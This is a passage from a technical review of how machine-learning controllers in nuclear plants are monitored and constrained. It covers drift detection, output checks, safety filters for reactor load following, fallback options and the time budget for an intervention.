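Over months and years, the plant's behavior drifts away from the calibration data. Suppose a monitor predicts coolant temperature, its normal errors have a standard deviation of 1°C, and an alarm threshold of 2.6°C gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the temperature sensor drifts upward by 1°C, the false-alarm rate rises to about 6%, and if it drifts by 2°C, the rate rises to about 28%.

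Drift can also hide a fault. Without drift, a fault that adds 3°C to the error would trigger the alarm on about 66% of readings. If the sensor has drifted 2°C in the opposite direction, the two together add only 1°C, and the alarm sounds on about 6% of readings.

Ageing changes the relationships between signals. As deposits build up on steam generator tubes, the same coolant temperature produces a lower steam pressure. A Mahalanobis monitor would keep using the old covariance. In the earlier example, if the true correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.80, about 16% of ordinary readings would exceed the 99% threshold.

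Such changes can happen within months. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) compares January and April data from an industrial air preheater, which uses hot flue gas to warm incoming air. The population stability index, which measures how far a variable's distribution has moved, ranged from 1.89 to 23.15. Analysts commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. Correlations between the variables also changed.

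A new fuel cycle causes a more sudden change. With more boron in the water, the same rod movement produces a different temperature response, although nothing is wrong. Engineers can recalibrate the monitor after refuelling, but they need data from normal operation in the new cycle, and they have very little of it in the first days.

A method called adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold continuously. Lin and colleagues give the update rule:

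δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, δₜ is the working value at time t, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The term eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers δₜ and widens the range, and each success narrows it slightly. If δ, γ and the starting value of δₜ are all 0.01, the average error rate after 10,000 readings must lie within one percentage point of the target, however the data have changed. At one reading a second, 10,000 readings take less than three hours.

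This is useful for putting a safety margin around a prediction, as Lin and colleagues do, but it is a poor way to set an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. If a sensor fails and the errors grow, the range widens until only about 1% of readings fall outside it again, so the alarm rate would eventually be about the same in a healthy plant and a faulty one.

### Single errors, persistent faults and slow drift

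How quickly a monitor should react depends on how long the error lasts. At 72 steps a minute, a wrong rod command moves the rods about one step if it lasts a second and 72 steps if it lasts a minute. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that one wrong output should not cause an accident in a system designed without single points of failure, but that a persistent error gives other faults time to coincide with it.

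One proposal uses three monitors that run together. The first checks the present reading against limits. The second checks recent readings for patterns such as oscillation, which no single reading can show. The third projects the current trend to see whether it will soon cross a limit. The proposal includes results only for the first monitor, which checked 11,000 images of car welds for blur and bad lighting. It caught 90% to 100% of the degraded images, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false.

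Dahm and colleagues trained a network to predict the neutron count in the PUR-1 reactor, scaled from 0 to 1, five seconds ahead. Their monitor raises an alarm if the average prediction error exceeds 0.07 over five seconds or 0.04 over sixty. An error of 0.5 that lasts one second brings the five-second average to 0.1 and sets off the alarm immediately. A steady error of 0.05 never exceeds the five-second threshold, but it brings the sixty-second average above 0.04 after about 48 seconds.

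On the spliced recordings, this monitor flagged about 81% of the falsified points, and its false-alarm rate in genuine operation was below 1%. Most misses came at the start of each false recording, before it differed much from the true values. The combination raised accuracy on the falsified data to 93%, compared with between 66% and 77% for a fixed threshold on each separate error.

This is strong evidence that such a monitor can catch large, sudden contradictions between signals. But the false-alarm rate in normal operation was about 0.8%, or 29 seconds in every hour, which would be a lot if each alarm removed the network from control. All the false recordings imitated a shutdown, and the team left slow sensor drift for future work.

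Detecting slow drift requires comparisons over days or weeks. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. A worn sensor causes data drift. Fresh fuel can cause concept drift, because the same temperature difference may require a different rod movement. Concept drift is harder to detect from inputs alone, since every input may still look familiar.

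Engineers can look for drift by tracking the model's errors, but *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that errors may rise only after the data have changed, especially when the change is gradual. Engineers can instead compare recent inputs with a historical sample. The sample has to stay fixed, because a reference updated every week would drift along with the plant.

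Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, measured how a fixed model performs when conditions change. They used a heated test loop in South Korea with the main components of a pressurised water reactor. Their network forecast 77 measurements over the next ten seconds. The fixed network's error exceeded a warning level 56.8% of the time during two kinds of operation that were absent from its training data. The best of several retraining schemes, in which a new model had to pass fixed tests before it replaced the old one, reduced this to 35.8%.

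The experiment was small, and the differences between the retraining schemes were uncertain. Even the best scheme left the error above the warning level more than a third of the time, so detecting drift is only a first step. Lim and colleagues add that aggressive updating can amplify sensor faults. Engineers therefore need to confirm that the plant has changed and that no instrument is failing before they retrain a network or recalibrate its monitor.

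### A trial of three monitors together

An aviation study by Dario and colleagues tested environment and health monitors together on an AI component and counted how many of the component's errors the monitors caught. None of the reactor studies does this. The component was a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

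The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles lay within a defined approach path. The second measured four properties of each image, such as brightness, and rejected values at the extremes of the training data. The third was a health monitor. It recorded the range of values in the network's last internal layer when the network was right, and rejected images that produced values outside that range. Their results convert into these rates:

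| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors. This is only a modest improvement over rejecting 41% of images at random, which would have caught 41% of the errors. The image-property monitor alone was barely better than chance. The approach-path monitor should be judged more leniently because it is meant to enforce the operating conditions, even when the network is right. The health monitor was the most selective of the three.

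The ranking reversed when the team corrupted the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The health monitor caught about 6% of these errors, evidently because the noise that misled the network left its internal values looking normal. The image-property monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. It also rejected nearly every image under the lightest noise, when the network was still right on about two thirds of them.

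Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use. The percentages do not apply directly to reactors, because reactor signals are simpler than images and better detectors exist. The trial still supports using both kinds of monitor, since each caught errors that the other missed.

### How far to rely on these monitors

Adelard has three main reservations, and the measurements largely support them. The first is that the training data determine what a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs treats as normal. If those data omit a kind of plant fault, the monitor has no examples of it either, and if they include bad readings labelled as normal, it learns to accept them. Most health monitors are even less independent of the AI, because they are part of it or depend on its outputs. For example, when the network failed on the noisy runway images,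 the monitor that read its internal values mostly failed too.

The second reservation is that a confidence value is not a probability, and Adelard advises against using one in any reliability calculation. Suppose a network gives 99.9% confidence on each of 10,010 inputs. It is right on all 10,000 inputs from normal running and wrong on all 10 from a plant fault. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, as its confidence implied, but it fails every time the fault occurs. An engineer who multiplied the frequency of that fault by 0.001 would underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

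Third, Adelard recommends that designers not rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. They should make the network itself more robust and examine in the hazard analysis what happens if it receives an unfamiliar input. Designers could also restrict the network to inputs they have tested, but this, like limiting its actions, reduces the benefit of using AI.

These objections apply much less to range checks, rate checks and cross-checks, which engineers can derive from instrument specifications and physics. Such checks are conventional software, and they catch common causes of bad network outputs, including broken wires and stuck sensors. An operator can reasonably claim credit for them in a safety case if the claim covers only the faults they detect.

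The statistical monitors are more useful for maintenance and early warning. If the Mahalanobis distance rises slowly over a month, engineers can recalibrate a sensor or retest the network before its commands get worse. A possible example is a false alarm that many detectors raised at Blayais in March 2007, when a high river flow and a strong spring tide made clogging likely. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have acted in time to prevent a trip.

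Within the control loop, a statistical alarm can justify a mild response, such as holding the rods still for a few seconds or asking the operator to look. A false alarm does little harm in that case, and a real one gives useful time to respond. Designers should still assume that the monitor will miss some unfamiliar inputs, so a separate check must assess how the resulting commands would affect the plant.

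## Checking and limiting the AI's outputs

A behaviour monitor checks the AI component's command, or the command's predicted effect on the plant. It can stop a harmful command whether the network received an unfamiliar input or made a mistake on an ordinary one. The monitor does not depend on knowledge of the network's internals. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers therefore do not have to verify such a monitor again each time they change the controller it supervises. After retraining a network, they would still need to measure how often the monitor rejects the network's commands.

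### Safe region, effective region and operational envelope

A behaviour monitor needs a boundary to enforce. Adelard describes the boundary with three sets of conditions:

- The safe region contains the conditions in which the system remains safe. Engineers derive it from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis.
- The effective region contains the conditions in which the supplier knows, from specifications and tests, that the system works well.
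- The operational envelope contains the conditions that designers expect in normal operation. It should lie inside both of the other regions.

For a network that sets control rod speed, the hazard analysis might show that the plant is safe while the coolant stays within 6°C of its target temperature. The supplier might have tested the network between 50% and 100% power. Designers could then choose an operational envelope of 60% to 100% power, with the coolant within 3°C of its target. If the grid needs only 45% power, the plant leaves the network's effective region but is still safe. A steam leak that lowers the coolant temperature by 7°C takes the plant out of the safe region, however well the network performs. Adelard wants monitors to intervene in both cases.

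A network can give a bad command even within its effective region, because its output can change abruptly between similar inputs. For example, it may work well at 70% and 80% power but give a bad command at 76%. A monitor that only confirmed that the plant was in the effective region would miss this error, so the command itself also needs a check.

A tight envelope is easier to monitor but reduces the benefit of using AI. If designers allowed the network only 1°C either side of the target, there would be fewer conditions to analyse and more time to react before the plant became unsafe. But an ordinary load change might push the temperature 2°C off target, and the fallback would then take over just when better control was most useful. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make the same point about output checks in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, noting that a monitor discards any command that breaks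 its rules, even if it is better than a conventional controller's.

In a nuclear plant, the envelope must also fit inside the limits at which the protection system trips the reactor. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) describes a layer that steers the plant towards a requested power while keeping it within assigned constraints. The layer is not meant to replace the protection system, which acts if the plant exceeds those constraints.

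### Limits, interlocks and invariants

The simplest behaviour monitor compares each command, u, with fixed limits. It accepts the command if:

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

When a command falls outside the permitted range, the monitor can reject it or clamp it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value. With limits of −20 and +20 steps a minute, a command for 35 becomes 20. Designers can also build a limit into the hardware, such as a mechanical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far.

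A rate limit, r, restricts how much the command can change between one control cycle and the next:

|uₜ − uₜ₋₁| ≤ r

Limiting how much the commanded rod speed can change between cycles prevents abrupt reversals, which would wear out the rod drives. But neither this limit nor a limit on the speed itself restricts the total movement over many cycles. A network that commands 20 steps a minute in the same direction for ten minutes can pass both checks in every cycle and move the rods 200 steps. Designers can also limit the total movement over ten minutes. However, any fixed limit must be safe in the worst plant condition, so it is stricter than necessary in most others.

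An interlock allows an action only when other equipment is in a specified state. In an everyday example from Hobbs and colleagues, a lift cannot move while its doors are open. In a cooling system, an interlock might accept a command to close one valve only if a parallel valve is open. Engineers can verify such a rule easily because it is short and its condition is either true or false, but they have to think of every dangerous combination in advance.

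An invariant is a condition that must always remain true, such as "the coolant is below its temperature limit". The monitor accepts a command when the predicted margin below the limit is at least zero. This test can come too late, because a plant can be within its limits and still be certain to exceed them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. They call the states within the limits the constraint set. The smaller safe set contains only the states from which the controller can keep the system within the limits indefinitely.

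A simplified reactor example shows how to calculate a safe set. The coolant is m degrees below its limit and warming at r degrees a minute. A conventional controller can reduce the rate of warming by 0.1°C a minute every minute, a figure written as a. The temperature will rise by another r²/2a before the controller stops it, so the plant is safe only if:

h = m − r²/2a ≥ 0

Here h is the margin that will remain once the temperature stops rising. If the margin is 3°C and the coolant is warming at 1°C a minute, the temperature will rise by another 5°C. The plant is still within its limit, but the controller can no longer keep it there. If the coolant is warming at 0.5°C a minute, the temperature will rise by only 1.25°C, which leaves a margin of 1.75°C.

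### Handing over to a trusted controller

A safety bag is conventional equipment that prevents an AI failure from making the plant unsafe. Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, describe a version that monitors the plant's measured state. If that state is within set bounds, the AI controls the next cycle. Otherwise, the plant's existing controller takes over. This gives the AI more freedom than checking each command would, because the monitor intervenes only at the last moment. This version works only if the plant changes slowly enough for the existing controller to recover.

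If nothing else keeps the plant safe, the designer has to prove that the monitor will hand over to the existing controller before the plant becomes unsafe, that this controller can then keep the plant safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make it fail. Winther and Fredriksen consider the task easier in a plant with a separate safety function, such as a reactor trip system. The safety bag then mainly prevents unnecessary trips, and the designer has to show that the new equipment cannot affect the safety function.

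Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RADICS*, tested a similar arrangement on simulated traffic lights. Cars averaged 6.2 metres per second under a learned controller in the traffic it was trained on, compared with 5.6 under a fixed timer. The team then removed most of the cars from seven of the eight entry roads. The average fell to 3.4 under the learned controller, although lighter traffic should have flowed more easily, and rose to 5.9 under the timer. A monitor that switched to the timer when traffic slowed below 4 metres per second raised the learned controller's average in the lighter traffic to 4.7. Adding a second monitor, which simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic, raised it to 5.1.

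Both monitors helped, but neither performed as well as the timer during the unusual traffic, because the learned controller had already caused congestion before they acted. The team chose a situation it knew the controller handled badly, so the test gives little evidence of how often a monitor would be needed. Wheatman and colleagues also restrict the method to systems in which no single decision can cause total failure.

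The Simplex architecture replaces the safety bag's set bounds with a recoverable region, R. This region contains all the states from which a trusted controller can keep the plant safe. The monitor predicts the next state, x′, and applies a rule set out in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022):

- If x′ is in R, the AI's command goes to the plant unchanged.
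- If x′ is outside R, the trusted controller's command goes to the plant instead.

In the coolant example, R contains every state in which h is at least zero. The margin is 3°C, the coolant is warming at 0.5°C a minute, and the network's command would raise that rate by 0.1°C a minute. One minute later h would be 0.65°C, so the monitor accepts the command. If the network then commands another increase of the same size, h would fall to −0.65°C, so the monitor rejects the command and the trusted controller stops the rise 0.65°C below the limit.

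Fighter aircraft already use this method with a human as the main controller. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up. The system takes over when that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it rescued an F-16 student pilot who had lost consciousness and was diving at the ground.

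The main weakness of Simplex is that engineers can rarely calculate the recoverable region exactly. The monitor may hand over control too late if their estimate is too large, and hands over unnecessarily if it is too small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem on a wheeled robot by calculating many small regions in advance and combining those that suited the current conditions. The monitor protected the robot from a learned controller, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. The robot model tracked only two errors, in position and heading. A reactor model has many more variables, so calculating the regions in advance would be much harder.

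A monitor can also intervene unnecessarily because it tests the AI's commands by how easily the fallback could take over. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a car driving in a clear lane, with a move to another lane as its fallback. One filter accepted the main controller's command only if the car could safely begin the lane change one control step later. It left the main controller in charge only 67.5% of the time, although staying in the lane was safe throughout. A filter that also checked whether the lane change could begin later never intervened. These averages come from only five trials, but the same problem could arise in a reactor, where a filter might reject a safe power change because the fallback would be difficult to start halfway through.

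### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves the AI's command unchanged until the plant is about to leave the recoverable region, then replaces it completely. A barrier function restricts the AI gradually as the plant approaches the boundary. The function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the acceptance test:

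h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

γ is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that one command may use. In the coolant example, h is 1.75°C. If γ is 0.2, the next value of h must be at least 1.40°C. The network's command to raise the rate of warming by 0.1 would leave 0.65°C, so it fails the check.

A safety filter based on a barrier function then looks for the acceptable command closest to the original. Here it would reduce the rate of warming by 0.028. With γ at 0.5, the filter would allow an increase of 0.064. With γ at 1, the next value of h only has to be at least zero, so the network's original command passes, as it did under Simplex.

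If h is not negative now, the test ensures that it will not be negative at the next step, and the same reasoning extends the safety guarantee to every later step. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) points out that the guaranteed minimum of h shrinks exponentially. With γ at 0.2, at least 10.7% of the original margin remains after ten steps.

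The guarantee holds only if every safe state has an acceptable command. The coolant example meets this condition because the conventional controller's strongest correction keeps h constant. A real reactor has several interacting variables and limits on how fast its equipment can act. Jäger and colleagues say that constructing a valid barrier function for such systems is an open problem. They add that the filter may have to solve a difficult optimisation in every control cycle and may not finish in time.

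Researchers disagree about how smoothly these filters act. Hobbs and colleagues expect them to avoid the abrupt changes of a Simplex switch, while Jäger and colleagues warn of rapid, repeated corrections near the boundary. Both could be right, because a filter that responds smoothly to the plant's state will still pass on noise in the measurements. For control rods, either effect could cause extra wear.

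The filter's predictions also have to be accurate. Kushwaha (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, used filters with learned models on simulated control tasks. On six of them, no run broke a limit that its filter protected. The filter worked on one of two navigation tasks and failed on the other, where the controls had less power to correct the motion. On walking and running tasks, the filter still allowed speeds above the limit on up to 2.4% of steps. A safety margin large enough to certify the result eliminated most of the performance.

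### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks a plan of several commands instead of only the next one. It simulates the plant over N steps and accepts the plan if:

- the plant stays within its limits at every step; and
- the plant ends in a terminal set, a group of states in which a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

For a reactor, the terminal set might contain states close to steady operation at constant power. Without the second condition, the filter could approve a plan that kept the reactor safe for 30 minutes but left no safe control action in the 31st.

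*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that always keeps a safe plan in reserve. For example, the filter approves a plan with three moves, A, B and C, and the plant carries out A. The filter then saves B and C and adds a fourth move, D, from the known controller. If the network's next plan is unsafe, the plant carries out B.

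The reserve plan is safe because the filter has already checked B and C, and D keeps the plant in the terminal set. The filter can repeat this process indefinitely. Hose and colleagues prove that the plant stays within its limits no matter how bad the network's plans are, provided that there is a safe plan at the start and the plant behaves as the model predicts.

The second condition is demanding. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor differences between the model and the real system can make a predictive filter fail. They propose a backup calculation that always has a solution and guides the system back to a state where the normal filter can work again. This helps after a small disturbance, but the system may exceed its limits while it recovers.

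### A filter for reactor load following

In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), of Framatome and the French university ENS Paris-Saclay, applied this kind of filter to a simulated pressurised water reactor. They trained networks for load following, which means changing the reactor's power to match demand. The networks set how much boric acid or pure water to add to the coolant, which the study treats as an operator's task, while a conventional controller moved the control rods.

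The aim was to control the axial offset, which measures how evenly the core produces power from top to bottom:

axial offset = (power in upper half − power in lower half) / total power

If the upper half of the core produces 48% of the power and the lower half 52%, the axial offset is −4%. An uneven core can overheat in one place even when its total power is acceptable. Load following makes the balance harder to keep because control rods enter from the top and reduce power there first. Over several hours, fission also leads to a build-up of xenon, a strong neutron absorber. After a power change, unevenly distributed xenon can slowly shift power from one half of the core to the other.

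Each power level has a target axial offset, and the study allowed a deviation of at most five percentage points. This limit is tight, because moving just 2.5% of the core's power from one half to the other changes the axial offset by five points.

The networks learned by imitating an optimiser, a program that uses a model of the reactor to search for the best plan for the next 30 minutes. Each plan contains three flow rates, each lasting ten minutes. The training set grew to about 115,000 decisions, one for every ten minutes of about 400 simulated 48-hour runs.

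The filter simulated each of the network's plans over 30 one-minute steps. It accepted the plan if the deviation stayed within 5 points at every step. Otherwise, the fallback optimiser calculated a new plan.

The team tested four network designs and trained each one 20 times. The first test used 500 new 48-hour runs of the same kind as the training runs. The second used 175 unfamiliar transients, in which demand could abruptly reverse direction during a power change. The results show the share of runs that stayed within the limit throughout, as an average for each design:

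| Test | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 familiar 48-hour runs | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% |
| 175 unfamiliar transients | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% |

The filter rejected about 1.6% of the plans in the familiar runs, or four to five per run at one decision every ten minutes, and 3.1% in the unfamiliar transients. Without the filter, the networks broke the limit in most of these transients, so a small number of bad decisions seems to have caused most of the violations. The rejection rate was almost the same for all four designs, although some imitated the optimiser better than others. The researchers suggest that a few inherently difficult situations caused most of the rejections.

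The reactor filter performed much better than the input and health monitors in the runway trial, which were little better than rejecting images at random. The filter had an advantage, since it could simulate a decision's consequences before they happened. The results are still good evidence for checking a command's effects directly where a reliable model exists.

The filter made the networks' plans safer but not otherwise better. On the familiar runs, the measure of deviation from the target was 5% to 9% higher than with the optimiser alone, and on the unfamiliar transients it was 14% to 26% higher. The optimiser also stayed within the limit in every run, because the team had included only runs in which it could do so.

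The network's advantage was speed. Simulating 48 hours took about 46 seconds with the filtered network and 312 seconds with the optimiser alone. But a single optimisation took at most about a minute on the team's workstation, which is fast enough for a decision every ten minutes. The network's speed would therefore matter mainly on the slower embedded computers that the researchers want to use. The fallback would also have to finish in time there, and it may be slowest in the most difficult situations.

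### How far the load-following results apply to a real reactor

The filter lacked the terminal set that Hose and colleagues' proof requires, because Beja-Battais and colleagues could not calculate one for such a complicated model. Without it, they had no guarantee that a safe plan would exist at the next decision. A plan could pass the 30-minute check and still lead to a state from which neither the network nor the optimiser could stay within the limit. This probably explains why a few runs failed even with the filter.

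A failure rate of 0.2% per run is low for an experiment but not for an operating plant. A reactor that followed load continuously would complete about 180 of these 48-hour runs a year, so it would exceed the limit about once every three years. The study does not report how far or for how long the filtered networks exceeded the limit. A brief deviation of 5.1 points would matter much less than one of 10, and the reactor's protection system would still be in place in either case.

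The team also ran 500 harder transients in which even the optimiser could not stay within the limit. The networks alone exceeded the limit by 20% to 44% more than the optimiser did, while the filtered networks did about as well as the optimiser. The filter therefore prevented the AI from making the violations worse, but it could not improve on its fallback. Staying within the limit would have required another measure, such as refusing the requested power change.

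Most importantly, the filter's model was probably the same as the simulated plant. The paper describes only one reactor model and reports no test with a mismatch between the two. If so, the filter could predict the effect of each plan almost perfectly, which it could not do for a real reactor. The researchers acknowledge that their check depends on an accurate model. The optimiser appears to use the filter's model too, so one modelling error could affect both the filter and its fallback.

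A small modelling error could cause the filter to accept a plan that takes the reactor over the limit. This would happen if the filter predicted a deviation of 4.8 points and the true value were 0.3 higher. Designers could make the filter reject any plan with a predicted deviation above 4.5 points, which would allow for errors of up to half a point. The filter would then reject more plans and use the optimiser more often. The study does not measure this trade-off.

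The simulated reactor was also simpler than a real one. The model divided the core into six layers from top to bottom and did not represent differences across its width. The networks received the exact amounts of iodine and xenon in each layer, which a real plant would have to estimate from other measurements. Demand was always known 30 minutes ahead. A useful next step would be to test the same filter on a more detailed reactor model, with measurement errors and changes in the fuel that the filter's model did not include.

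### Single commands and long plans

The load-following filter could check the network's plans because they were short and simple. Each plan contained three flow rates, ranging from 10 kilograms per second of added water to 3 kilograms per second of boric acid. In steps of 0.1 kilograms per second, that range contains only 131 rates. Engineers could simulate each rate from 10,000 plant conditions, a total of 1.31 million short runs, and find the dangerous combinations of flow rate and plant condition before the network entered service.

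When an AI component controls only a single actuator or flow rate, Adelard thinks engineers can have some confidence that they have listed all the ways its output can be wrong, such as a flow that is too high or too low. Engineers may be unable to predict when the network will make these errors, but they can give a monitor a rule for each type of error.

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. An agent managing a whole power reduction might adjust the boron concentration, change the turbine load, start and stop pumps, and ask an operator to confirm a reading. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about 10 trillion sequences of ten actions, far too many to analyse in advance.

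A monitor could still simulate a single fixed plan, but an agent usually chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. If each action could have three results, a ten-step plan would have 59,049 branches. The monitor would also have to predict how operators and other systems would respond.

Predictions become less reliable as plans get longer, a problem that Hobbs and colleagues also describe for recovery manoeuvres. If a model's temperature prediction drifts by 0.1°C a minute, it is off by 3°C after 30 minutes and by 48°C after eight hours. The load-following filter avoids this by checking a new plan every ten minutes. This works because its limit on the axial offset applies in the same way at every step.

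A long plan may not have such a simple test. Adelard points out that designers usually specify an autonomous system by the goals it should reach and the states it should avoid, and that they can easily leave something out. An agent might take one cooling pump out of service for maintenance and, an hour later, start a test that makes a second pump unavailable. Each action could be acceptable on its own. An interlock that counted the available pumps would prevent the second action, but only if someone had thought to include it.

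For these reasons, Adelard expects full autonomy to be practical only where the system has no safety significance or where external barriers limit what it can do, as with a robot in an enclosed space. Designers who want to use an agent's planning ability in a control system could restrict the agent to one bounded request at a time, such as a new power target. A monitor could check each request before the plant acted on it, and a conventional controller could decide how to reach the target.

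## What happens after a monitor intervenes

When a monitor rejects an AI component's command, a fallback has to take control of the plant in whatever state the AI has left it. In the traffic-light trial, for example, the fixed timer took over roads that the learned controller had already congested. A useful fallback must be able to handle the state it starts from and act before the plant reaches a limit.

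Some disturbances need no fallback. Adelard describes cases where the plant leaves its normal operating envelope but stays within the safe and effective regions, and the AI brings it back unaided.

### Five kinds of fallback

The mildest option is to hold the last command that the monitor accepted. This needs only a stored value and a plant that is close to balance, but designers must choose what to hold. If a network's last accepted command was a rod speed of 10 steps a minute, holding that speed for five minutes moves the rods another 50 steps, whereas holding the rod position stops them. A pressurised water reactor tolerates still rods for a while because its temperature effects correct small imbalances. Holding fails when the imbalance is too large for these effects to correct, or when it keeps growing, as it can when xenon builds up over several hours.

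A conventional controller restores active control. It must be receiving live measurements before it takes over, and engineers must have tuned it for the present conditions. Plants already have conventional controllers for rods and feedwater. But a faulty sensor, such as a turbine pressure channel that fails low, can cause both the AI and the conventional controller to act on a false reading.

For many uses of AI, there may be no conventional backup, and Adelard expects a person to take over. An AI component that improves on an existing function is an exception, because the older system can serve as the backup. In the load-following study, the backup was the optimiser that the networks had learned to imitate.

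Reducing power moves the plant further from most of its limits, but it requires working rods or boron control, a turbine that can follow and a grid that can do without the electricity. At 5% of full power a minute, a fast rate for a large reactor, going from 100% to 50% takes ten minutes. The change also disturbs the xenon in the core, which can create the kind of imbalance the AI was meant to prevent. If the original fault is in the rod drives, the power reduction may depend on them too.

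An operator who takes over control needs an alarm they will notice, displays that show the plant's true state, manual controls and enough time to act. Operators can handle situations that no designer foresaw, but they may also misread ordinary ones.

A reactor trip is the most drastic fallback. It requires a working protection system, trip breakers that open and control rods that fall freely, normally in two to three seconds. Even a successful trip cools the plant suddenly, removes a large generator from the grid and may be followed by a xenon build-up that delays the restart. CNSC, ONR and NRC list not unduly stressing reactor protection systems as a key safety principle. A monitor that tripped the reactor whenever it detected a doubtful command would violate that principle.

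Designers can arrange these fallbacks in order of severity. A monitor could first stop the rods, then switch to the conventional controller after a few seconds, then start a power reduction if the temperature kept rising. The protection system would still trip the reactor at its own limits. Each stage takes time, however, so a fast fault may allow only one.

### Why a trip does not end the need for control

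A trip stops the chain reaction, but the fission products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. Immediately after a trip from long operation at full power, this decay heat is about 6% to 7% of the reactor's previous output. It falls to between 1% and 1.5% after an hour and about 0.5% after a day. For a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than six kilograms of water a second.

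Pumps and valves must keep supplying water to cool the core for days after a reactor shuts down. This cooling failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The reactor tripped within seconds of the first fault, but a relief valve stuck open and the plant lost coolant. Operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, although the chain reaction had stopped hours earlier.

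A reactor trip is a good fallback for an AI component that moves control rods, because the rods are then in the core and the component has nothing left to control. A trip alone is not enough if the component controls feedwater or cooling pumps, because the reactor still needs cooling afterwards and a conventional controller or an operator must take over that task.

### The time budget

A fallback works only if the whole intervention fits into the time available:

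detection time + decision time + actuation time < time to reach the limit

A simplified reactor model shows how short that time can be. The reactor is at full power and must stay below 118%. A bad command suddenly adds a reactivity, ρ, of 0.0005 (50 pcm), which takes five rod steps if each is worth 10 pcm. The model treats all the delayed neutrons as one group and omits temperature effects. The delayed neutron fraction, β, is 0.0065, and the nuclei that emit these neutrons decay at a rate, λ, of 0.08 per second.

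Power first jumps, because the prompt neutrons respond almost at once while the supply of delayed neutrons still reflects the old power:

power after the jump = β / (β − ρ) = 0.0065 / 0.0060 = 1.083, or about 108%

It then grows more slowly as the supply of delayed neutrons catches up. The reactor period, which is the time power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72, is:

T = (β − ρ) / (λρ) = 0.0060 / (0.08 × 0.0005) = 150 seconds

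The time from the jump to the limit is therefore:

t = 150 × ln(1.18 / 1.083) = about 13 seconds

A monitor that checks the plant every second could fit its work into this time. Suppose it waits for three suspicious readings to avoid reacting to noise, and the conventional controller then reinserts the rods at 72 steps a minute:

| Stage | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Three suspicious readings | 3.0 seconds |
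| Monitor's calculation | 0.5 seconds |
| Switch to the conventional controller | 0.5 seconds |
| Reinsertion of the rods by five steps | 4.2 seconds |
| Total | 8.2 seconds |

This leaves a margin of nearly five seconds. If the monitor waited for ten readings, the total would be 15.2 seconds and the intervention would finish too late.

A real pressurised water reactor would probably respond more gently. With the NRC's figure of 10 pcm for each 1% of power, warmer fuel would cancel the added 50 pcm once power had risen by about 5%. But the monitor may have less time than the example allows. Many Westinghouse reactors trip on high power at about 109%, which the simplified reactor reaches about one second after the jump. No monitor that waits for three readings could prevent that trip. If the reactor started at 90% power, the monitor would have about 17 seconds.

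A monitor that runs once a minute is too slow for control rods. After a bad rod command, there is about a one in five chance that the next check comes before power reaches 118%. If the command comes just after a check and nothing else intervenes, power reaches about 162% before the next check. Once a minute is also too slow for turbine valves, which can close in under a second. It is usually too slow for feedwater valves, because a steam generator can reach its low-level trip about a minute after losing feedwater.

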